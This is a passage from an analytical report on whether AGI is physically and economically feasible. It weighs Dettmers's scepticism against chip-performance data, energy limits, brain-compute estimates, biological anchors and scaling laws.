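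Even without that inflation, they find a lot of progress. They put the doubling time for prices at about five years, which implies that 16-bit speed per dollar has doubled roughly every two years. By the same rough calculation, memory speed per dollar has doubled only about once a decade. Both figures are averages over nearly twenty years, though, and could hide a slowdown since 2018.

Comparing individual chips gets around this. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for 16-bit arithmetic.

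| Chip | Launched | Operations per second | Power | Joules per operation | Operations per byte of memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 300 W | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² | 140 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 290 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 280 |

Dettmers is wrong to date the peak in GPU performance per cost to 2018. The V100 already had 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, but the B200 is still 18 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic and uses less than a fifth as much energy per operation. If performance per cost had peaked in 2018, the B200 would have to cost at least 18 times as much as the V100. Reported prices are closer to three or four times as much.

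He may still be right that progress is slowing. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that chips have been approaching the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print, and that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, got around this limit by joining two pieces of silicon. Each half of a B200 does only 14% more 16-bit operations per second than an H100. Most of the B200's speed gain over the H100 therefore came from using more silicon, although energy per operation also fell by more than a third.

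### One or two more years of scaling

Along with his claim about chips, Dettmers argues that steady progress in general takes exponentially growing resources. Particle physicists, for example, have spent billions on ever larger experiments and still don't know what dark matter is. He thinks the same applies to ideas, because most new ideas in a crowded field only refine existing ones.

Under AI scaling laws, each equal step of improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Suppose each step takes ten times as much. If chips become ten times cheaper to use between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving and the first step costs $1 billion, the next three cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers believes AI companies used to be in the first situation and are now in the second. He gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement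 becomes physically infeasible.

But companies have been in something like the second situation for years. The growth rates that Heffernan cites imply that larger clusters and longer training runs alone would have multiplied compute by about 2.6 each year since 2018, and that faster chips raised this factor to about 3.6. If chips stopped improving, scaling would slow, but it would continue until money, factories or power stations ran short. That may happen soon, but the timing would depend on economics rather than physics.

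Dettmers also believes there is little left to gain from better designs. He calls the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, close to physically optimal because it has simple ways to combine nearby information and bring in distant information. However, a network can use a chip very efficiently and still need far more examples than necessary to learn. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could eventually have the same effect as increasing compute by about twelve orders of magnitude. That figure is speculative, but Dettmers's argument about moving data does little to rule it out.

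One of his own examples weakens his argument. He says the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have matched the leading models using few resources, and he concludes that expensive data centres could lose their value. If he's right about those companies, the resources needed for a given level of ability are falling, which makes AGI more feasible.

Dettmers's prediction runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can say yet whether it is right. He also expects the gains from arranging chips better within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. Developments in 2026 don't suggest that scaling has already stopped. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and early estimates suggest that a Rubin rack is about twice as fast as a Blackwell rack at 16-bit arithmetic. New models are clearly more capable than those of late 2025, although better training methods account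 for part of the improvement. A good test will be whether models trained on the new hardware improve as much with each tenfold increase in compute as earlier ones did.

### An earlier forecast

Dettmers has predicted an imminent limit before. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, posted as tim_dettmers and probably in 2020, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers and that the hard limits on chips would all arrive "within a couple of years". Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, a square centimetre of chip can only shed so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. The comment's date is inferred from his mention of having written about the subject five years earlier, as his blog post comparing brains with deep learning came out in 2015.

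He considered two more orders of magnitude of capability realistic and anything beyond that "wishful thinking". He also expected communication between chips to limit the size of clusters, though he thought networks that are easier to divide up might allow another one or two orders of magnitude.

In 2020 the language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By 2025 the largest runs took about a thousand times as much, on clusters of 100,000 chips. That increase is more than his two orders of magnitude but within the three or four he allowed in total. So far, computing has stayed within the limit he forecast but has kept growing for longer than he predicted. In his 2025 post, he again predicts that this growth will end in one or two years.

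Dettmers's view in the comment also depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which required a system that never makes "silly" mistakes and always responds like a competent person. He wrote that if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely agree with a colleague who expected it. He saw quantum computing as the only hope for meeting the stricter definition, and thought it might overtake classical machines in about 2035.

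### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to his employer, Together AI, Fu thinks that large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' top speed, and that models in everyday use often use less than 10%. He expects part of the improvement to come from training with 4-bit numbers.

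Fu also argues that current models don't yet reflect the newest hardware, because companies trained them on older chips. Running 100,000 B200 chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed would supply about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times as much as the 20,000-chip run in the earlier example.

Together AI sells computing power, so it benefits when people believe that more computing will bring results, but Fu's figures can be checked. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, a post on the blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, uses public information to calculate a utilisation of about 37% for DeepSeek-V3, nearly twice Fu's figure. The two figures probably differ because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This means that 37% of the 16-bit top speed is only 18.5% of the 8-bit top speed.

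Raising chip utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, but engineers will never achieve all of it because chips have to wait for data and for each other. Utilisation has stayed roughly constant for years despite engineers' efforts to raise it, because larger clusters spend more time communicating, which cancels the gains. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may reach only a third or a quarter of the utilisation of ordinary training.

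AI might help tune software to make better use of chips. In the January 2026 podcast debate with Dettmers, hosted by Turck, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. He called this the "final boss" of programming tasks. If he's right, companies could tune their software for many more models and chips than their few specialists have time for.

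Fu's argument doesn't refute Dettmers's. Better utilisation is a one-time gain, and Dettmers already counts 4-bit numbers as the last item on his list. The tenfold improvement Fu hopes for equals about seventeen months of growth at the fivefold annual rate Heffernan reports for compute. That would move a deadline from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The improvement would make AGI feasible only if AGI needs no more than about ten times the compute companies could otherwise supply, and neither man shows how much it needs.

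### The least energy a computer can use

Physics does set a minimum for ordinary computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a certain amount of heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered to make up for it. The least heat that achieves this is

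E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, it comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary chips erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the chip has lost the information about which one did.

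A B200 uses 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at top speed, about 150 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. The real room for improving chip efficiency is much smaller than this gap of eight orders of magnitude.

An operation on 16-bit numbers involves far more than one erasure. If it passes through about a thousand logic gates and each erases roughly one bit, the gap shrinks to a factor of 150,000. The chip also has to be reliable, and heat can flip bits by accident. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If E equals Landauer's limit, that chance is one half. A chip with billions of fast transistors may need a chance of about 10⁻²⁶, which requires an E of about 60kT, or 87 times the limit. This reduces the gap to about 1,700, before counting the energy needed to send signals along wires, which makes up much of a chip's power use.

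These numbers are rough, but they show why estimates of the realistic room for improvement are much smaller than eight orders of magnitude. Forethought expects about two more orders of magnitude from the current kind of chip, and about six in total if technology approaches Landauer's limit.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory use less energy than the limit implies. Researchers have built only very small demonstrations, and nobody knows whether a useful machine is practical.

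### The energy needed for a training run

Energy is one resource for which it is possible to put an upper bound on what people can supply. The energy a training run needs is

energy = total FLOP × power ÷ (top speed × utilisation).

An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. A B200 at full speed would use less, but no real run reaches full speed. At 40% utilisation, assuming it draws full power throughout, a B200 uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. The last two columns of the table multiply the B200's energy efficiency by Forethought's figures of two and six orders of magnitude. World energy use is about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

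| Training run | H100 at 100% | B200 at 40% | 100 times more efficient than the B200 | 1,000,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.2 TWh | 0.3 TWh | 0.003 TWh | 300 kilowatt-hours |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 200 TWh | 310 TWh | 3.1 TWh | 310,000 kilowatt-hours |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 120 years of world energy use | 190 years | 1.9 years | 31 TWh |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 120 million years of world energy use | 190 million years | 1.9 million years | 190 years |

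The totals in the table cover only the chips. A one-gigawatt site can run 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, or 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so cooling, networking and other equipment more than double those totals.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about fourteen times the size of the earlier example, and its chips would use as much electricity as roughly 30,000 American homes do in a year. The chips for a run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁹ FLOP, would use 31 TWh, or about 0.1% of the world's annual electricity. This would be a huge project, but it is physically possible with existing chips, which is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that physics leaves only a year or two of scaling.

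A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need about as much electricity for the chips alone as the United Kingdom uses in a year. No improvement to the current kind of chip would make a run of 10³⁵ FLOP affordable. Even if chips became a million times more energy-efficient, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much energy as the world uses in nearly two centuries.

With B200s, 1% of the world's annual energy would power a single run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Chips a hundred times as efficient would raise that limit to about 5 × 10³², and running them for ten years at the same annual energy use would raise it to 5 × 10³³. Energy alone could therefore rule out AGI if every route to it takes more than about 10³⁴ FLOP and chips never improve far beyond the current kind. If some route takes 10²⁹ FLOP, it would still need a lot of energy, but not enough to rule AGI out.

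*Why AGI Will Not Happen* gives no figure for the compute that AGI requires. Dettmers's argument that AGI requires more compute than can be supplied depends on his much older comparison with the brain. His estimate of the brain's computing power is far higher than those of most other researchers.

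## Estimates drawn from the brain and from evolution

Brains are the only systems that everyone agrees have general intelligence, so they are an obvious place to look for a value of R. Because the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, researchers have to estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do the same work. Forecasters use the term "biological anchor" for an estimate of AGI's compute that starts from the brain or from evolution.

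The estimates differ widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilisation could perform, uses a central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and puts the range in the literature at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Dettmers's figure is about 10²¹.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses, and each spike that arrives makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

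FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the calculation. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. A simple model of a spike's effect takes about one FLOP, but he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

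Many other processes occur in a neuron, but Carlsmith counts a process only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. He guesses that chemical signals and non-neuronal cells add little to the total, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He is less sure about learning, but thinks it plausibly fits within the same range.

He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

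Carlsmith's range estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks would be enough, but somebody might design a bridge that needs fewer. His range is therefore weak evidence about the minimum, which a sceptic would need to know to argue that AGI requires too much computing.

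### Why Dettmers's figure is so much higher

In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. His main reason was that dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals, can produce spikes of their own. He thought this made a single neuron comparable to a convolutional network.

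Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, replied in 2021 with *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, which writes the calculation out:

One estimate of the brain's computation is 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 time steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5) ≈ 10²¹.

The 5 after the synapses and the last 5 both stand for recent time steps. Dettmers assumed that the effects of a signal linger, and he counted a separate operation for each combination of past moments. Arranged in the same form as Carlsmith's calculation, the two estimates look like this:

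| | Dettmers | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Updates per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per update | 6,250 | 1 to 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The estimates roughly agree on the number of synapses. They differ because they make different assumptions about how often a computer must process each synapse and how much computation that takes each time.

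Byrnes objects most strongly to multiplying synapses by branches. Any one branch holds only a small fraction of a neuron's synapses, so there is no reason to do a calculation for every pairing. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that means handling 10,250 items instead of 2.5 million pairs. He also thinks a program could keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over the last five steps every time. Most synapses have also been silent for the past few hundred milliseconds, which saves roughly another factor of ten.

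Together these changes cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000. Dividing Dettmers's number by that gives 2 × 10¹⁶, which is within Carlsmith's range, but Byrnes asks readers not to treat the result as his own estimate. He was arguing only that the case for 10²¹ fails. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident than ever in this part of his reply.

Byrnes seems right about the branches, which alone account for a factor of 250, but that doesn't prove 10²¹ is wrong. Carlsmith mentions a very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron that could imply about the same total for the whole brain, although nobody has shown that a machine needs that much detail to do what the neuron does.

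Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound, because it leaves out protein signalling, changes in gene activity and much else. Byrnes replies that a transistor is also enormously complicated to model in full, and only a tiny part of that complexity does any computing. Dettmers also argues that the brain uses so much of the body's energy that evolution must have optimised it very heavily, and he thinks it rather arrogant to expect engineers to do better. But evolution optimised the brain under constraints that a data centre doesn't have. Carlsmith lists limits on volume, energy and genome size, slow and unreliable parts, and the impossibility of starting again.

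Dettmers partly conceded this in forum comments he posted as tim_dettmers, where he allowed that machines might exceed the brain's computing abilities by other physical means and might be superior to people in many respects. He would not call such a machine AGI, because it would be so unlike human talent. His estimate of 10²¹ is therefore at most a lower bound on copying the brain in a particular way.

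### Checking the count against circuits and energy

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a program can already do and scale up from the computing power that program needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that the retina only detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, and newer neural networks that predict its output may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith's results for the brain run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is too wide a range to be very informative.

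Carlsmith applies the same method to vision. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If this kind of task occupies 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and the network would need 100 times more computation to match a person's accuracy, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith describes his inputs as "very made-up".

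AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar conclusion, that machines running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Such comparisons probably underestimate the brain's capacity, because researchers can only make them for tasks that programs already do well.

Dettmers thinks the bottleneck is moving data, so comparing communication instead of arithmetic may be a fairer test of his view. AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross the brain's connections and compared this with how fast supercomputers can follow links in a network. According to Carlsmith, who hadn't checked the estimate, it implies 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is above Carlsmith's preferred figure but thousands of times below Dettmers's.

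The brain's energy use sets a rough ceiling on how much it can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's limit. At Dettmers's figure of about 10²¹ operations per second, it would spend 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules on each operation, only about six times the minimum for erasing a single bit. An ideal computer that used today's multiplier circuits could perform only about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on the same power. This makes Dettmers's figure look too high but doesn't prove it is, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP and may not erase bits in the same way.

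### Emulating a whole brain

The most literal way to build an AGI from a brain would be to scan one and emulate it. The computation required depends on how much detail the model needs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the requirements in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. The last column of the table below converts their figures into the power that B200 chips would draw at 40% utilisation.

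| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 kilowatts |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1.1 megawatts |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10²² | 11 gigawatts |
| The same, plus chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | More than half the world's energy use |
| Location of each type of protein complex | 10³⁰ | Six times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
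| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | The output of 30,000 Suns |

Most experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at a workshop expected to need something between the second and fourth rows, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Computing at the bottom of that range is affordable now, but not at the top.

They also forecast when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level. For 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, one trend gave 2019 and another gave 2042. The 2019 forecast was wrong, because reaching that speed at 40% utilisation still takes about 1,100 B200s, which cost $33 million to $44 million at $30,000 to $40,000 each.

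Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers still don't know which biological details matter. Simulations on large GPU clusters have approached the scale of the human brain, but with simplified neurons. For models of mammalian brains, the main hardware bottlenecks are memory and the links between chips rather than arithmetic, which fits Dettmers's point about moving data.

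A more basic problem is that nobody has the data to put into the model. No method can yet record every spike in any animal's brain. Mapping a neuron's connections cost about $16,500 in the original work on the roundworm *C. elegans* and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

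Emulation may therefore be infeasible for a long time. This affects R only if emulation is the route to AGI that needs the least computing, and no large AI company is trying to build AGI this way.

### One lifetime of learning

Carlsmith points out that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. So even if we knew the brain's speed, we would not know how much compute it would take to produce a machine that thinks as well as a person does.

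Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, took this up in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the world: a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated its training compute in several ways:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs from birth to adulthood.
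- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that runs about as fast as the brain and estimate its training data from the behaviour of existing networks. They differ in how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well, from seconds to years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and very long episodes of training.
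- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the history of life.

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, clearly wasn't AGI, even though Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much.

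This refutes the idea that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough whatever the learning method, but 10²⁴ FLOP may still be enough for a better method. The example run earlier in this report used 23 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person about four thousand lifetimes of 32 years to read without stopping. Children learn from far less language, so they must get more out of it or start with more built in.

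The brain's speed could also be higher than 10¹⁵. The table shows how much that matters. It is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and on the assumption that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The running costs use the earlier figures of 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per B200 and $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | 32 years of learning (FLOP) | Years from Grok 4 | B200s to run one copy at 40% | Yearly rent |
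|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | Already passed | 1 | $22,000 to $36,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | Already passed | 110 | $2 million to $4 million |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 5 | 1.1 million | $22 billion to $36 billion |

Even if Dettmers is right about the brain, a very large project could supply the computing for a lifetime of learning. The bigger obstacle would be the cost of running the trained system. An artificial worker would rent for more than $20 billion a year, which is completely uneconomic, and chips a hundred times as efficient would still leave the annual bill in the hundreds of millions. This is the best case that AGI is possible but not feasible, but it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that is probably far too high.

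The lowest estimates in the table also have a problem, because they count only arithmetic, not memory. If a machine needed one byte of memory for each of the brain's synapses, it would need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, and a B200 holds less than 2 × 10¹¹. A single copy would then occupy hundreds or thousands of chips while using very little of their computing capacity. A company could avoid most of that waste by running many copies from the same stored parameters, as companies do with current language models.

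### The whole of evolution

A person doesn't start learning from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain before birth, and the lifetime anchor leaves that work out. Cotra's evolution anchor includes all of it. She supposed that about 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems were alive at any time, with an average of 10⁴ FLOP per second each, roughly the level of a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, this comes to

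10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The time to close a gap at a steady rate of growth is

years = log(compute required ÷ compute of the largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

If compute grows fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it will reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in log(2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ log 5, or about 20 years. At threefold growth it would take 30 years, and at twofold growth 47. In theory, then, companies could repeat the whole of evolution by the mid-2040s if fivefold growth continued.

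They can't, because even vastly more efficient chips would need as much energy for it as the world uses in nearly two centuries. Extrapolating a growth rate across fourteen orders of magnitude in 20 years means little without checking what that growth would consume.

If AGI requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, the sceptic is therefore right. If a lifetime of learning is enough, the total stays below the 10³⁴ FLOP or so at which energy alone would rule AGI out, even with Dettmers's estimate of the brain's speed. Where the requirement falls between these two cases depends on how much of evolution's search has to be repeated to build AGI.

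### Do engineers have to repeat the search?

Engineers can probably skip most of the computation evolution used. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP went to worms, insects and other animals without human-level intelligence. Engineers can select directly for the abilities they want.

Engineers also have a more informative way to search. An animal's whole life affects natural selection only through the number of offspring the animal leaves. The usual method of training a neural network calculates, for each batch of examples, how to change every parameter to reduce the error. Engineers can also use what evolution has already produced, by studying brains and training networks on the huge amount of text people have written.

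None of this establishes how large the saving is. A sceptic could reply that engineers have copied the products of human intelligence without finding whatever lets a child learn so much from so little data, and that finding it might take most of the computing. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would take.

Evolution succeeded with 10⁴¹ FLOP, but that figure isn't a safe upper limit, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a million suitable planets. Everyone who wonders about the question lives on one of those planets and sees that evolution succeeded there. They would see the same thing if intelligent life evolved on every suitable planet, so its presence on Earth is little evidence of how hard the search was. If the rate were one in a million, an engineer who reran evolution should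 expect to need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

This observer selection effect also weakens Guerzhoy's argument that people are unlikely to exist if producing them is intractable. In a large enough universe, even an exponentially unlikely event can happen somewhere, and if observers depend on that event, they will exist only where it has happened.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution still provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before either group had complex brains. If such abilities arose several times independently, the steps that led to them probably weren't very unlikely. This evidence doesn't cover the steps before the lineages split, or the last step to human-level intelligence,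 which happened only once on Earth.

How much the selection effect matters also depends on a dispute about probability. Some philosophers think a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which favors theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Others reject that inference. Shulman and Bostrom analyzed both approaches without settling the dispute.

### Criticism and revisions

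Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, pointed out in 2022 that the evolution anchor also omits the environment, since it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the predators, food and weather that determined which animals survived. A crude simulation might be enough, but the total computation could still be well above 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the brain and a computer use their resources so differently that matching the quantities means very little, and that the compute AGI needs depends on how much its designers know. He pointed to Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of 10¹³ calculations per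 second on schedule, but no human-level AI appeared.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued Cotra's framework more for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. That use is reasonable, but both bounds are uncertain. GPT-4 shows that passing the lifetime anchor doesn't guarantee AGI, and the selection effect means that passing the evolution anchor doesn't guarantee it either.

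Yudkowsky's criticism undermines the anchors but doesn't help the sceptic. If knowledge can substitute for compute, a large anchor isn't evidence that R is large. Cotra's own revision doesn't help the sceptic either. In August 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had adopted a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research itself, and had come to think that training on short tasks, the neural-network anchor that needs the least compute, was more likely to be enough.

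## What added computing power has bought so far

Researchers can also try to estimate R without reference to the brain, by training AI systems of different sizes and measuring how much each increase in compute improves them. Companies use these measurements to justify larger clusters, while sceptics extrapolate the same measurements to a scale where the cost is impossible to meet.

### The scaling formula

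At each point in a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one in eight gives a loss of about 2.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the average loss fell along a smooth curve:

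L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. A 5% reduction takes only about 2.8 times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that this formula must eventually fail, because the loss can't reach zero. Even a perfect predictor wouldn't know which of several suitable words a writer had picked. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, allows for this with a formula that has a floor:

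L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The other two terms are the avoidable loss from the model being too small and having seen too little text. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's group trained to test it.

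*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a fixed compute budget allows either a larger model or more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split and shows that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with the budget. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. With a hundred times the compute, it is therefore best to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

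With that split, the avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^−0.178, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute, or nearly 90 times with the original paper's constants. Both figures are far below a million because the million-fold figure is for the whole loss. If the later formula is right, no amount of compute would halve the whole loss of a large model, since most of that loss is unavoidable.

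The table applies Besiroglu and colleagues' fit to runs of several sizes, assuming the best split for each. The last column is the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (as for GPT-3) | 0.18 | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 7 × 10²⁵ (the earlier example) | 0.067 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
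| 5 × 10²⁶ (as for Grok 4) | 0.047 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.012 | 1.83 | 16.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 | 16.2% |

These numbers are rough, because the fit comes from much smaller models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs, tested it on larger ones, and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models that may change outside the measured range.

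### Projections that end in impossible totals

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 papers to compare the accuracy of AI systems with the computing power behind them. The best error rate on ImageNet was then 11.5%. Extending the trend, they estimated that an error rate of 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute, about 10²⁸ FLOP, at a cost of $100 billion, and that 1% would take 10³⁷ FLOP. They didn't expect anyone to pay for this, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stop improving.

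A second curve fitted the data about equally well, and on that curve the 5% target takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the 1% target takes 10¹²⁹. The two curves differ by a factor of a hundred million at the 5% target, the first one beyond the data.

Google's CoCa model reduced the ImageNet error rate to about 9% in 2022, and researchers have since largely moved on to other tests, partly because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Computing has also become cheaper. The more moderate of Thompson and colleagues' two projections for reaching 5% error was 10²⁸ FLOP, counting chips at their full rated speed. At the rents given earlier, that would now cost about $3 billion to $5 billion, which is no longer an impossible sum, although nobody has a reason to spend it on image classification.

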